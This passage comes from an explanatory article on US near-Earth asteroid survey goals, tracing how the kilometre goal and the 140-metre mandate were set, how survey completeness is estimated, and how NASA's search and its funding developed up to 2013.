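# Quantified asteroid survey goals and what they did for long-term funding

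## How astronomers count near-Earth asteroids

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them closer to the Sun than 1.3 times the Earth–Sun distance. At the start of December 2026, astronomers knew of 43,227 such asteroids and 125 such comets, according to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). A large one could devastate a region or worse if it struck Earth, but with enough notice a spacecraft might push it off course. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART probe into an asteroid moon about 150 m across and shortened the moon's orbit by 33 minutes. To do the same to an asteroid headed for Earth, astronomers would need to find it years to decades before impact, according to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025).

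JPL's *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects* (2018) outlines the two numerical goals the United States has set for finding near-Earth objects. In 1998 Congress asked NASA to find at least 90 percent of those larger than 1 km within ten years (the kilometre goal, also known as the Spaceguard goal). In 2005 Congress also required NASA to find 90 percent of those at least 140 m across by 2020 (the 140-metre mandate). Astronomers have met the first goal but missed the second, and by most estimates they have still found fewer than half of the objects it covers.

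An authorization is a law in which Congress sets what a federal agency should do and sometimes limits how much money the agency may receive for it. An appropriation is a separate law, normally passed every year, in which Congress gives the agency money to spend. Congress can legally require an agency to do something without appropriating money for it, and such a requirement is called an unfunded mandate.

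### Which objects count

The figure of 1.3 refers to perihelion, the point of an orbit closest to the Sun. CNEOS, NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, gives it in astronomical units (au). One au is about 150 million km, the average distance from Earth to the Sun. The definition excludes comets that take 200 years or more to orbit the Sun, and the vast majority of the remaining objects are asteroids. The term "near" is used loosely, since most of these objects do not come close to Earth.

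CNEOS classes a near-Earth object as potentially hazardous if its orbit passes within 0.05 au of Earth's orbit (about 7.5 million km, or some twenty times the distance to the Moon) and it is bright enough to suggest a diameter of about 140 m or more. Earth and the object may reach the point where their orbits are closest months apart, so the label describes what could happen over a long time and does not forecast a collision. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Analysis of Alternatives* (2007) used a smaller minimum diameter of about 50 m, and estimated that about 21 percent of near-Earth objects of any given size would be potentially hazardous. The kilometre goal and the 140-metre mandate both cover all near-Earth objects above their size limits, whether or not they are potentially hazardous.

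### What an impact does

The damage an asteroid does depends on its speed, angle, composition and point of impact as well as its size, so any list of effects by diameter is rough.

The standard example of an asteroid about 20 m across is the one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (Deam, Devillepoix and colleagues, 2025) gives it a diameter of about 19 m and an energy of 500 kilotons of TNT. The shock wave shattered glass and injured many people. Asteroids 25 m across hit Earth once a century on average, according to the *Reference Sheet* for an exercise about a fictional asteroid.

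For a 140 m asteroid, the same sheet lists regional devastation, an energy of 300 megatons (600 times Chelyabinsk) and an interval of 20,000 years between impacts. NASA's 2007 report estimated that damage grows from citywide to the scale of a US state or a seaboard at roughly this size, and a later section explains how a NASA team arrived at it. The interval is uncertain. Nugent and colleagues simulated five million near-Earth objects for 150 years each and counted three hits on Earth. Scaled to an estimated 22,800 real objects, that gives one impact in about 11,000 years. One more hit would have changed the estimate to about 8,000 years, and one fewer to about 17,000. Two other recent studies they list give one impact in 25,000 years.

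An impact by an object 1 km across would have global effects. It would throw dust into the upper atmosphere, which would cool the planet, and falling debris could start fires on several continents. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) estimated that objects this size or larger hit Earth about once every half a million years. At around 10 km, the dust could stop photosynthesis. An object of about that size is the most likely cause of the extinction of the dinosaurs. Researchers have little direct evidence to check their models of global effects, so they rely on traces of ancient impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear weapons tests.

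### From a moving point to a catalogue entry

JPL's *How a Speck of Light Becomes an Asteroid* (2017) describes how surveys detect asteroids. A telescope photographs the same patch of sky at least three times, with several minutes between exposures. An asteroid shifts against the background stars from one image to the next. Software picks out the moving points, and an observer checks that each is a real object and not a reflection from a nearby star or a faulty pixel. The survey team then compares each point's position with the predicted positions of every object in the catalogue of the Minor Planet Center, a NASA-sponsored clearing house in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

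If nothing in the catalogue matches, the observer sends the coordinates to the Center, which posts them on a confirmation page under a temporary label and computes an approximate first orbit. Other observatories look for the same object and send in their own measurements. After two or three nights, the Center usually has enough measurements to confirm a near-Earth object. It then publishes the orbit and gives the object a lasting designation that begins with the year of discovery. NASA funds most of this work. In 2017, two NASA-funded surveys, Catalina in Arizona and Pan-STARRS in Hawaii, made about 90 percent of new discoveries using a total of four telescopes.

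The next step is impact prediction. A few nights of measurements fit a range of slightly different orbits, so a JPL system named Sentry searches for any possible path that would bring a known near-Earth object to Earth within the next hundred years. When it finds one, CNEOS adds the object to a public risk table so that observers know to measure it again. In most cases, JPL reports, the new measurements narrow the range and rule out the impact. The successor system, Sentry-II, can assess impacts with odds as low as a few in 10 million, according to JPL's *NASA's Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online*.

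ESA keeps its own risk list, which held 2,221 objects in December 2026. The asteroid Apophis used to be on it. According to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026), radar measurements in March 2021 cut the uncertainty in Apophis's position during its 2029 flyby from hundreds of kilometres to a few, which excluded a collision in 2068. The estimated risk fell only because astronomers had learned more. Researchers call this retired risk, meaning the part of the estimated danger that disappears once they have found an object and shown that it is not on course for Earth.

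An object stays in the catalogue even when a telescope closes or a grant runs out. Every later survey compares the moving points it detects with the whole catalogue, so even a chance sighting improves the object's known orbit. But if astronomers have seen an object only briefly, its predicted position soon becomes too uncertain to be useful, so follow-up observations matter almost as much as discovery. Observers already need larger telescopes to keep tracking one recent discovery, 2026 VY8, on its current pass.

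The population of large near-Earth asteroids hardly changes on any timescale that matters to a space agency. Objects drift in from the main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, and Deam and colleagues estimate that they stay for less than 10 million years on average. Even if the average stay were only one million years, a steady population of 900 or so kilometre-sized asteroids would gain a new member roughly every 1,100 years. Each year's discoveries therefore add to those of earlier years, and a search can come as close to finishing as its telescopes allow.

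### Brightness as a stand-in for size

Both national goals specify diameters, but a visible-light telescope records only a point of light and its brightness, which depends on where the asteroid is. Astronomers correct for position by calculating the absolute magnitude, H, which is the brightness the asteroid would have at 1 au from both the Sun and the observer, with its lit side in full view. A larger H means a fainter object, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness.

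To get from H to a diameter one also needs the albedo, the share of sunlight that the surface reflects. A big dark asteroid and a small pale one can look the same. The reflected light grows with the albedo and with the area of the disc, hence with the square of the diameter D. Turned round to give the diameter, the relation is

D = (1329 km / √albedo) × 10^(−H/5)

where 1329 km is the diameter of an asteroid with an albedo of 1 and an H of zero. CNEOS publishes the same formula in logarithmic form. Every five magnitudes change the diameter by a factor of ten.

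Astronomers usually measure progress toward the kilometre goal by counting objects with an absolute magnitude (H) below 17.75, and progress toward the 140-metre mandate by counting those with H below 22. They convert H to diameter with the formula 1329 km / √albedo × 10^(−H/5), commonly assuming an albedo of 0.14. This gives 1.00 km for H = 17.75 and 0.141 km, about 140 m, for H = 22. Counting by H is less accurate than counting by diameter, because an asteroid of H = 22 with a dark surface (albedo 0.05) would be about 240 m across.

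### A fraction with an estimated denominator

Completeness is the number of objects found above a size limit divided by the number that exist. Astronomers take the first number from the catalogue and have to estimate the second. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) listed 874 known asteroids larger than 1 km and an estimated 50 still to find, so 874 of 924, or 95 percent, had been found. For asteroids larger than 140 m, it listed 11,373 known and about 14,000 still to find, or 45 percent completeness. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) uses different size ranges and gives completeness of about 95 percent at the kilometre scale, 40 percent between 140 m and 1 km, and 10 percent between 45 m and 140 m.

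One way to estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered is also used to count wildlife. Suppose an ecologist tags 100 fish in a lake, later nets 50, and finds that ten have tags. The tagged fish seem to make up a fifth of the total, so the lake holds about 500. For asteroids, being in the catalogue is equivalent to having a tag. *Near-Earth-object survey progress and population of small near-Earth asteroids* (Harris, 2014) takes all the objects of a given size that a survey detects over some period and calculates what share were already known. If nine in ten were, the catalogue is, to a first approximation, 90 percent complete for that size. Dividing the number of known objects of that size by that share gives the total population.

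The first approximation overestimates completeness because some orbits bring asteroids into easy view more often than others. The easily seen asteroids are more likely both to be in the catalogue already and to turn up in the next search. In an extreme case, Harris found that among asteroids about 10 m across, surveys detect those that approach Earth very slowly nearly 1,000 times more efficiently than the rest. He corrects for this bias by using a computer model of the orbits and the survey to work out true completeness from the share of re-detections. At small sizes, where surveys re-find few or no known objects, he extrapolates from the model, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the extrapolation.

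The method has held up well for large objects. In *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated*, Harris and Chodas (2021) applied it separately to four surveys with different equipment and search patterns and found no significant difference between the results. Using a new model of the orbits also barely changed the result. They estimated that there are 940 ± 10 asteroids with H below 17.75. They also corrected a flaw in Harris's earlier work, where the Minor Planet Center's rounding of H to the nearest tenth had shifted the boundaries of his size classes by 0.05 magnitudes.

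Estimates agree less at 140 m. In *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023), Grav, Mainzer and colleagues simulated the major past and current surveys on a model population and calculated that they should have found about 38 percent of it so far. Nugent and colleagues compare this with two other estimates, of about 47 percent and about 55 percent. Some of the spread may come from revised values of H, since the 55 percent is Harris and Chodas's published figure, and Grav and Mainzer consider their own result consistent with that work after recent recalculations of H. Taken at face value, the estimates imply very different amounts of work. Astronomers knew of 10,502 objects of this size in mid-2023. If that was 55 percent of the population, the 140-metre mandate requires about 17,200 total discoveries; if it was 38 percent, the mandate requires about 24,900.

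## How the kilometre goal was set, 1990 to 1998

Scientists had been discussing the danger of impacts for about a decade before Congress took an interest. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and others proposed that an impact had ended the age of the dinosaurs, and in 1981 NASA held a workshop on the hazard in Snowmass, Colorado. In 1989 the asteroid Asclepius, then known as 1989 FC, passed close to Earth. According to NASA's *Introduction* to the study that followed, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, responded by recommending research on how to find such objects faster and how to stop them. It took its recommendations to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees NASA.

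In September 1990 the committee asked NASA for two studies, one on detecting Earth-crossing asteroids and one on deflecting or destroying them. It wanted a "dramatically" higher detection rate but named no size, percentage or deadline.

### The 1992 Spaceguard report

David Morrison, an astronomer at NASA's Ames Research Center, chaired the detection study. His group had 24 members from four continents, met three times in 1991, and published its NASA report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, in January 1992. The name "Spaceguard" comes from a similar project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*.

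The group estimated that about 2,000 Earth-crossing asteroids were larger than 1 km and that astronomers knew of fewer than 10 percent of them. At the existing discovery rate, a nearly complete census would take more than a century. To speed this up, the group wanted to detect asteroids of this size out to 200 million km, roughly the distance to the inner edge of the main asteroid belt. A dark asteroid 1 km across is very faint at that distance, about magnitude 22, and a telescope needs a mirror of at least 2 m to detect it. The group proposed a network of six telescopes with 2.5 m mirrors. In the group's computer simulation, the network found 91 percent of the potentially hazardous asteroids above 1 km in 25 years.

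In the summary chapter of *The Spaceguard Survey*, the group estimated that each telescope would cost $8 million: $6 million for the instrument and its building, $1 million for detectors and $1 million for computers. With a coordination centre, the network would cost about $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. The group expected other countries to pay more than half of this, and its suggested schedule for new NASA spending peaked at $8 million a year.

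Nobody built the network. At a House hearing in March 1993, George Brown, the California Democrat who chaired the committee, acknowledged that members new to the subject would be sceptical because no asteroid had killed any of their constituents. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told Congress that the idea had very little support outside Brown's committee at the time.

### The 1994 request and the Shoemaker report

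In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark clouds about as large as Earth. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology happened to be working on a NASA authorization bill, H.R. 4489, at the time. The published record of its drafting sessions, *H.R. 4489--NASA Authorization Act, fiscal years 1995 and 1996* (1994), covers 12, 13 and 20 July, the last during the week of the impacts.

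The committee added a clause on asteroids, reprinted in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999). It would have required NASA, "to the extent practicable", to catalogue within ten years all comets and asteroids larger than 1 km whose orbits cross Earth's. The committee also wanted a plan by 1 February 1995. In August, without waiting for the bill to pass, NASA appointed an eight-member committee under Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, to write the plan.

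Shoemaker's committee finished NASA's *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* in June 1995. It had simulated 1,000 asteroids on orbits that pass near Earth's, calculated where each would appear in the sky at every new moon for ten years, and counted how many a given telescope would detect. The best strategy was to photograph the whole accessible sky every month, even though this required short exposures that would miss the faintest objects. The US Air Force had sponsored the development of large electronic light sensors that read out quickly and recorded more than 75 percent of the light reaching them. The committee concluded that these sensors would let astronomers use fewer and smaller telescopes than Morrison's group had proposed. It asked for two telescopes with mirrors of about 2 m, one of which was already under construction, and one or two existing telescopes of about 1 m.

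The plan would cost $24 million over the first five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. The committee expected it to find 60 to 70 percent of the objects above 1 km within a decade, by the end of 2006, and more than 90 percent five years later. The survey might reach 90 percent by 2006, but only with help from the Air Force and other countries. If NASA kept spending about $1 million a year, astronomers would find about 25 percent in ten years and would not reach 90 percent until the middle of the 21st century.

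NASA sent the report to Congress with a cover letter that "effectively rejected" the recommendations, as Morrison (2000) recalled in his email newsletter, *NEO News*. Morrison was a participant writing from memory five years later, but his account fits what NASA did next. In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, the planetary scientist Chapman (1998) told Congress that very little had come of either study. Spacewatch, one of the main searches, got only about a quarter of its money from NASA and most of the rest from private donors. Chapman said that at the May 1998 discovery rate, finding 90 percent of the objects larger than 1 km would take nearly a century.

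### Pilcher's promise

Asteroids were in the news in the spring of 1998. In March, headlines around the world reported that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, might hit Earth in 2028. Astronomers ruled out the collision within a day, and Chapman pointed out that they could have done so months earlier if anyone had had time to examine data already on the Internet. The film *Deep Impact* was in cinemas by May, and *Armageddon* was due that summer.

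On 21 May the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics held a hearing on asteroids. A NASA memo on it, *Asteroids* (1998), records that the chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, criticized the agency for not funding the search at the level Shoemaker's committee had suggested. He said NASA had no trouble finding $50 million for the Vice President's project to broadcast pictures of Earth, but could not find a few million for asteroids.

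Carl Pilcher, NASA's witness, ended his written testimony by saying that NASA was "committed to achieving the goal" of detecting and cataloguing 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than 1 km within ten years. He told the subcommittee that NASA had doubled the search budget to $3 million a year and would keep it at that level or higher. Morrison later remembered the figure as about $3.5 million. NASA would not build a new 2 m telescope; Pilcher said planned upgrades to existing telescopes could do the job.

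Two other witnesses doubted that this would be enough. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory said funding was a third to a half too low. Chapman expected that a few million dollars a year would get the existing projects working properly, but he thought reaching the goal would take either new, larger telescopes or several that the Air Force had in storage.

### A promise, not a law

Documents from the 1990s do not support the many accounts that say Congress requested or mandated the goal. JPL's history of its tracking work and EarthSky both describe a congressional request in 1998, while the National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* describes a mandate.

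In the 1990 text, the committee asked only for studies. It also refers to itself by name ("The Committee therefore directs"), as committees do in the reports that accompany bills. Such a report states what the committee wants from an agency but does not have the force of law. The 1990 index to the Congressional Record's *Space Policy* entries lists such a report for that year's NASA bill.

The committee drafted the 1994 clause as law, but the bill seems to have died. The Congressional Record's 1994 index, under *Space Policy*, lists House debate on H.R. 4489 on 8 August and Senate consideration on 5 October, but no enactment. The asteroid clause was probably not the reason, since Clinton (1994), in *Statement of Administration Policy*, objected to parts of the bill on the space station, payments to Russia and satellite imaging but did not mention asteroids.

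The people involved in 1998 did not treat the kilometre goal as law. Three weeks after the hearing, Chapman (1998), in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, traced it to the Shoemaker report and described it as "recently adopted by NASA". At the hearing he had called it an "as-yet-unfunded" part of the agency's scientific strategic plan. The goal began as a committee's request in 1994 and became a commitment when NASA's witness made a promise in 1998. Congress put the later 140-metre mandate into statute, which may be why writers assume it did the same with the first goal.

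### Where the three numbers came from

The figure of 1 km comes from estimates of how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Morrison's group was mainly worried that dust from an impact would cause massive crop losses. The group put the threshold at a diameter of 1 to 2 km and an energy of around a million megatons of TNT. In a 1994 essay, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro put it at about 1.5 km but only 100,000 megatons.

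One kilometre was at the cautious end of the range of sizes considered dangerous to civilization. Impact energy grows with the cube of the diameter, so if a 140 m asteroid carries 300 megatons, a 1 km asteroid carries about 110,000 megatons and one of about 2 km carries a million. Chapman, who usually spoke of mile-wide asteroids, told Congress that 1 km was well within the uncertainty about what could cripple civilization.

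The ten-year deadline came from the House committee's clause, and nobody had calculated that a survey could finish in that time. Morrison's group had estimated that its network of six telescopes would need 25 years. Shoemaker's committee, which NASA had asked for a ten-year plan, said its programme would need about 15.

The clause called for finding "all" the objects, which was impossible. Comets that take thousands of years to orbit the Sun are too far away to see with telescopes for nearly all of that time, so astronomers cannot count them all. Even among asteroids, the last few are the hardest to find. Morrison explained in 2000 that astronomers read "complete" as 90 percent because a survey is never really complete. They already knew the figure from the 1992 simulation, which gave 91 percent, and from the Shoemaker report. Chapman justified it to Congress by explaining that once astronomers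 had found 1,800 of 2,000 asteroids and shown them to be safe, the chance of an unexpected impact would be ten times smaller.

### When the ten years began

Pilcher did not give a start date. That became a problem in August 2000, when Morrison announced in his newsletter that the survey was about half complete. By the end of June, astronomers had found 410 near-Earth asteroids brighter than H = 18, the cutoff they then used for 1 km. If there were 900 in total, as a recent estimate suggested, the goal required finding 810. Morrison gave the deadline as 2009.

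Alan Harris of JPL, who had served on Shoemaker's committee, replied that Morrison was celebrating too early. He asked what date the deadline was counted from and suggested 1997 or 1998 at the latest. He also argued that the survey was too slow. In the previous twelve months astronomers had found 90 of the 550 or so asteroids that were still missing. Harris calculated that if they kept finding the same fraction of the remainder each year, they would reach 90 percent in 2015.

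Harris divided 550 by 90 and mistakenly got eight years as the time scale of the search. The correct answer is about six, which gives a date of around 2010 by the same method. But Harris had a second reason for pessimism that does not depend on this error. His survey models showed discoveries slowing down more than the simple calculation assumes, and he concluded that the rate was too low by a factor of about three.

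Morrison replied that, as he recalled, the ten-year figure dated from 1994, but he thought NASA had committed itself only in 1998, when it raised the budget and opened a program office at JPL. At a meeting in Turin in June 1999, NASA officials had said that the ten-year period had begun. Chapman then sent both men the closing passage of Pilcher's testimony and said he assumed that the ten years ran from the day of that testimony, 21 May 1998. Morrison accepted 1998 as the start and moved the deadline to the beginning of 2008. NASA later settled on the end of 2008, the date given in its *A Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003).

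### Why NASA changed its mind

NASA had turned down a plan in 1995 that promised less than Pilcher did three years later.

| | 1992 report | 1995 report | 1998 commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescopes | Six new, 2.5 m | Two of about 2 m, plus one or two existing of about 1 m | Upgrades to existing telescopes |
| Cost | $50 million, plus about $10 million a year, shared between countries | $24 million over five years, then $3.5 million a year | $3 million to $3.5 million a year |
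| Objects above 1 km found | 91% in 25 years | 60–70% in 10 years, over 90% in 15 | 90% in 10 years |

The lower price explains only part of the change. Over ten years, the Shoemaker plan would have cost about $41.5 million and NASA's own version $30 million to $35 million. The saving was small for an agency that, by Pilcher's account, expected to spend about $1 billion on asteroid and comet missions over the same decade. NASA also avoided building a new telescope and could spread the money among existing search teams.

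In 1995 Shoemaker's committee could only predict how well the new detectors would work. By May 1998 LINEAR, a search in New Mexico run by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had been using them for a few months and was finding nearly twice as many potentially hazardous asteroids as all the other programmes combined. These results gave Pilcher some grounds for saying that existing telescopes would be enough, although Chapman looked at them and disagreed.

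NASA was also under political pressure. Pilcher was answering a subcommittee whose chairman and senior Democrat both wanted the survey, two months after a worldwide false alarm. The promise was also fairly safe for NASA, since it was not legally binding and the deadline was ten years away. NASA did not say publicly which of these reasons mattered most. The pressure probably determined when NASA acted, and LINEAR's results made a cheap programme look credible.

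By 2000 it was too late to go back to the more expensive plan. Morrison estimated that meeting the 2008 deadline would take two to three times as many discoveries a year, but new 2 m telescopes would take so long to build that they would hardly speed up the survey. Harris thought it would be quicker to wait for LINEAR to complete it.

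## Finding the kilometre-sized asteroids, 1998 to 2011

LINEAR, which Harris expected to finish the survey, had two telescopes with 1 m mirrors at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. It used technology that engineers had developed for watching satellites, and the Air Force and NASA shared the cost. In August 2000 Morrison listed how many asteroids brighter than H = 18 it had found in each half-year, next to the total for every other search:

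| Half-year | LINEAR | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 1998 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| July–December 1998 | 29 | 10 | 39 |
| January–June 1999 | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| July–December 1999 | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| January–June 2000 | 41 | 12 | 53 |

LINEAR made 132 of the 182 discoveries, or nearly three-quarters. The other searches together found about ten asteroids in each half-year, so almost all of the increase in the discovery rate came from LINEAR. All the searches together raised the number known from about 230 at the end of 1997 to the 410 that Morrison announced.

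### From LINEAR to Catalina

Discoveries of kilometre-sized asteroids continued at about 100 a year. Harris and Morrison counted 587 known in late January 2002, and NASA counted 619 at the end of September. According to the National Academies, LINEAR made more than half of all near-Earth asteroid discoveries, large and small, from 1998 to 2004.

The Catalina Sky Survey, run by the University of Arizona, overtook LINEAR in 2005. Catalina's largest telescope had a 1.5 m mirror and could detect objects of magnitude 22, about six times fainter than LINEAR's limit of magnitude 20. An observer also checked the images for faint moving points the software had missed. Because Catalina had telescopes in Arizona and Australia, astronomers could usually observe a new object a second time on the same night.

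Two older searches closed before the deadline. The Near-Earth Asteroid Tracking program, which used telescopes in Hawaii and California, ran until April 2007, according to the National Academies' *Current and Near-Term NEO Observation Systems*. It found 64 asteroids that were probably at least 1 km across. Lowell Observatory in Arizona ended its search in February 2008. Astronomers had already found most of the large asteroids, and the smaller telescopes were of little use for anything else.

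The published totals of known kilometre-sized near-Earth asteroids barely rose between 2003 and 2007, probably mostly because the definition changed. Astronomy's *When will search programs find more than 90 percent of near-Earth objects* put the number known at the end of 2003 at just over 700. Nearly four years later, James Green of NASA told a House hearing that it was 724 (*Testimony of James Green, Hearing on Near-Earth Objects*, 2007). For many years astronomers had assumed an average albedo of 0.11, which gives an asteroid 1 km across an absolute magnitude (H) of 18. After a 2004 study they raised the albedo to 0.14, which moved the cutoff to 17.75, as the National Research Council explained in *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). Asteroids with an H between 17.75 and 18 then dropped out of the count.

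### Testing Harris's forecast

Harris's forecast that the survey would reach 90 percent in 2015 assumed exponential decay. If N asteroids are missing and astronomers are finding R of them a year, the decay time τ is N/R, and the number still missing after t years is

N × e^(−t/τ)

With Harris's figures of 550 missing in mid-1999 and 90 found over the next year, τ is 6.1 years and not the 8 he wrote. The goal allowed 90 of the assumed 900 asteroids to stay missing, so the time needed is

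t = 6.1 × ln(550/90) = 6.1 × 1.81 ≈ 11 years

This gives a date of mid-2010. Harris had allowed 16 years, twice his eight-year figure.

The assumed total affects the projected date as much as the arithmetic error does. In 2002 Morrison told Congress there were roughly 1,100 kilometre-sized asteroids. With that total, 750 were still undiscovered in mid-1999, the decay time is 8.3 years, and the survey would reach 90 percent in 2015. Harris's date was therefore about right for a larger population, although he said he was using the new, lower estimate.

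He also expected a real survey to slow down more than this model allows, because the remaining asteroids are the hardest to see. *A Strategy for Finding Near Earth Objects with the SDSS Telescope* describes simulations, published by Jedicke and others in 2003, in which LINEAR could not reach the goal by 2008. In those simulations, only a dedicated search down to about magnitude 21.5 could do so.

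Edward Weiler, NASA's associate administrator for space science, rejected such forecasts at the October 2002 House hearing where Morrison also testified. He said they were based on individual searches, not on the current performance of the whole effort, which he expected to improve. He had some evidence for this, because astronomers knew of 587 asteroids by January 2002, while Harris's model, with its arithmetic corrected, gives about 540. Catalina later provided the deeper search that the simulations called for. These improvements probably offset much of the slowdown Harris expected, because the survey seems to have passed 90 percent between 2009 and 2011, close to the date the simple model gave.

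### The missed deadline

Lakdawalla reported in *DPS* (2007) that astronomers at an October 2007 conference seemed to accept that they had already reached the goal or would reach it by the end of 2008. A month later, Green told Congress that astronomers would find about 50 more large objects by the end of 2008, bringing NASA "very close" to 90 percent of an estimated 940. But the projected total of 774 was only 82 percent of 940. Green's statement makes sense only if he was also counting 64 known comets, which would raise the share to 89 percent, but Harris's estimate of 940 covered only asteroids.

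Harris marked the tenth anniversary of Pilcher's promise with a commentary in *Nature*, which Morrison (2008) reprinted in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency*. Harris wrote that "the pedantic answer is no" to the question of whether the survey had met its goal. Astronomers had found 742 of his estimated 940 asteroids, or 79 percent. Lindley Johnson of NASA Headquarters used almost the same count, 744, but got 86 percent. Morrison attributed the difference to another estimate of the total, which would have to be about 865. Adding the 64 comets to Johnson's 744 and dividing by 940 also gives 86 percent.

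The deadline passed at the end of 2008. Two weeks later Stephen Larson, who managed the Catalina survey, said astronomers were "about 85 percent there", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Numbers on NEOs* (2009). The National Research Council gave the same figure in 2010 and said NASA was close to the goal.

NASA faced few consequences for being late. Its promise had no legal force, and Green had told Congress in 2007 that the programme, at about $4 million a year, had full funding through 2012. The delay also added little danger, because asteroids of this size hit Earth only once every 500,000 to 700,000 years. With a fifth of them still undiscovered, the chance of an unforeseen impact during the three extra years was about one in a million.

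### The 2011 announcement

On 29 September 2011 NASA announced that astronomers had found 93 percent of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km and had met the goal (JPL, *NASA Space Telescope Finds Fewer Asteroids Near Earth*, 2011). The evidence came from WISE, a space telescope with a 40 cm mirror that mapped the whole sky in infrared. The heat an asteroid gives off depends mainly on its size and very little on its albedo, so WISE could detect dark asteroids that visible-light surveys tend to miss. Its data also let astronomers estimate diameters to within about 10 percent.

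*NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (Mainzer, Grav and colleagues, 2011) analysed 428 near-Earth asteroids that WISE detected between January and August 2010, before its main coolant supply ran out. Of these, 314 were already known and 114 were new. The software searched for moving points in the same way whether or not an asteroid was already known, so the sample was much less biased than the catalogue of known asteroids.

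To count the large asteroids already known, the team began with 250 whose measured diameters were above 1 km. For most of the others they had only H, so they assumed the same mix of albedos as among the 250. This gave 911 ± 17 known asteroids larger than 1 km.

To estimate how many large asteroids remained undiscovered, the NEOWISE team started from the 16 that WISE had discovered. They simulated the WISE survey on 25 artificial populations of 50,000 asteroids each, calculated the share it would detect at each size, and scaled up the 16 accordingly. They estimated that 80 ± 9 were still to be found and that the total was 981 ± 19. The 911 already known were 93 percent of that total.

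These figures do not quite add up, since 911 and 80 make 991, but the share is still 92 percent. The small number of discoveries is a bigger problem, because a count of 16 has a random error of about four, or a quarter. The number missing could easily have been anywhere from 60 to 100, which puts completeness between 90 and 94 percent.

Mainzer and colleagues described their error ranges as lower limits, partly because observers had lost 22 possible near-Earth objects before anyone could confirm them. They also left out comets, which the goal included. They wrote in the body of the paper that the goal had "essentially been met" and in the conclusion that it had been "met and exceeded", but their data support the more cautious wording.

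The number of known kilometre-sized asteroids had risen from 742 to 911 in about three years, and new discoveries probably account for only part of this. Astronomers had added just 18 between October 2007 and June 2008. Mainzer's team counted by diameter rather than by H, so they could include dark asteroids too faint for the old cutoff. NASA's figure for August 2025 is lower, at 874.

By 2011, astronomers believed they had found every near-Earth asteroid around 10 km across, but they could still miss fairly large ones. In 2009 they discovered 2009 HC82, which is 2 to 3 km across and orbits the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets. Asteroids that stay mostly inside Earth's orbit are also hard to find because they appear close to the Sun when viewed from the ground.

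### Whether the work was finished

An agency that reaches a fixed goal has a reason to stop. In 2002 Weiler told the House subcommittee that NASA was "a bit ahead of schedule", but that it was premature to extend the search to smaller objects because nobody yet knew how many there were and no independent study had compared the telescopes that might find them. He also said that NASA should take no part in a later search unless the search needed a space telescope, since other agencies knew more about ground-based telescopes. If that view had prevailed, reaching 90 percent could have ended NASA's ground-based programme.

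Rohrabacher, who still chaired the subcommittee, said it was some comfort to know about the objects that could destroy the whole Earth, but he would be more comfortable knowing about those that could destroy Southern California. Morrison suggested asteroids 200 to 300 m across as a logical next target, provided that someone first worked out the costs and benefits. NASA had already appointed a team to study the technical options. Congress passed the 140-metre mandate in December 2005, when more than a fifth of the kilometre-sized asteroids had still not been found.

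Congress could therefore hold NASA to a second goal before the agency could announce that it had met the first. In November 2007 the new subcommittee chairman, Mark Udall, acknowledged the progress on large asteroids but said that "much more remains to be done". In *Testimony of Chairman Mark Udall, Hearing on Near-Earth Objects* (2007), he criticized NASA for having no plan beyond the existing survey. Green replied that budget constraints ruled out a new programme. The second goal made it harder for NASA to treat its work as finished, but it did not bring funding for the larger search.

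Astronomers disagreed about how much further the search should go. In his 2008 commentary, Harris suggested reconsidering the 140 m target because asteroids of that size were rarer than expected and the cost of finding asteroids rises steeply as they get smaller. He still supported new surveys for their scientific value. In 2010 the National Research Council recommended that the search continue even after NASA reached a goal, both to find the remaining objects and to catch new arrivals. For kilometre-sized asteroids, finding the remaining objects is a much better reason than catching new arrivals, which come perhaps once in a thousand years.

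Some statements in 2011 made the survey sound finished. In JPL's video *WISE Finds Fewer Asteroids near Earth* (2011), Mainzer said that astronomers had "satisfied the goals" of the survey. When she presented the result at a conference, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post called the survey "now complete". In its announcement, NASA also estimated that there were far fewer mid-sized asteroids than astronomers had thought, which might mean a smaller hazard. But NASA added that more than 15,000 asteroids of at least 100 m were still undiscovered, and Johnson said that ground-based observers were still finding more.

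The search did not slow down. In April 2013 Donald Yeomans, who ran NASA's near-Earth object office at JPL, told the House science committee that astronomers were finding about 1,000 near-Earth objects of all sizes a year, 50 percent more than in 2007. He said NASA had exceeded the kilometre goal and there was "still much work to be done" (*Statement of Donald K. Yeomans*, 2013). He estimated that 50 to 100 objects larger than 1 km were still missing, along with about 13,000 larger than 140 m.

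## The 2003 risk study behind the 140-metre target

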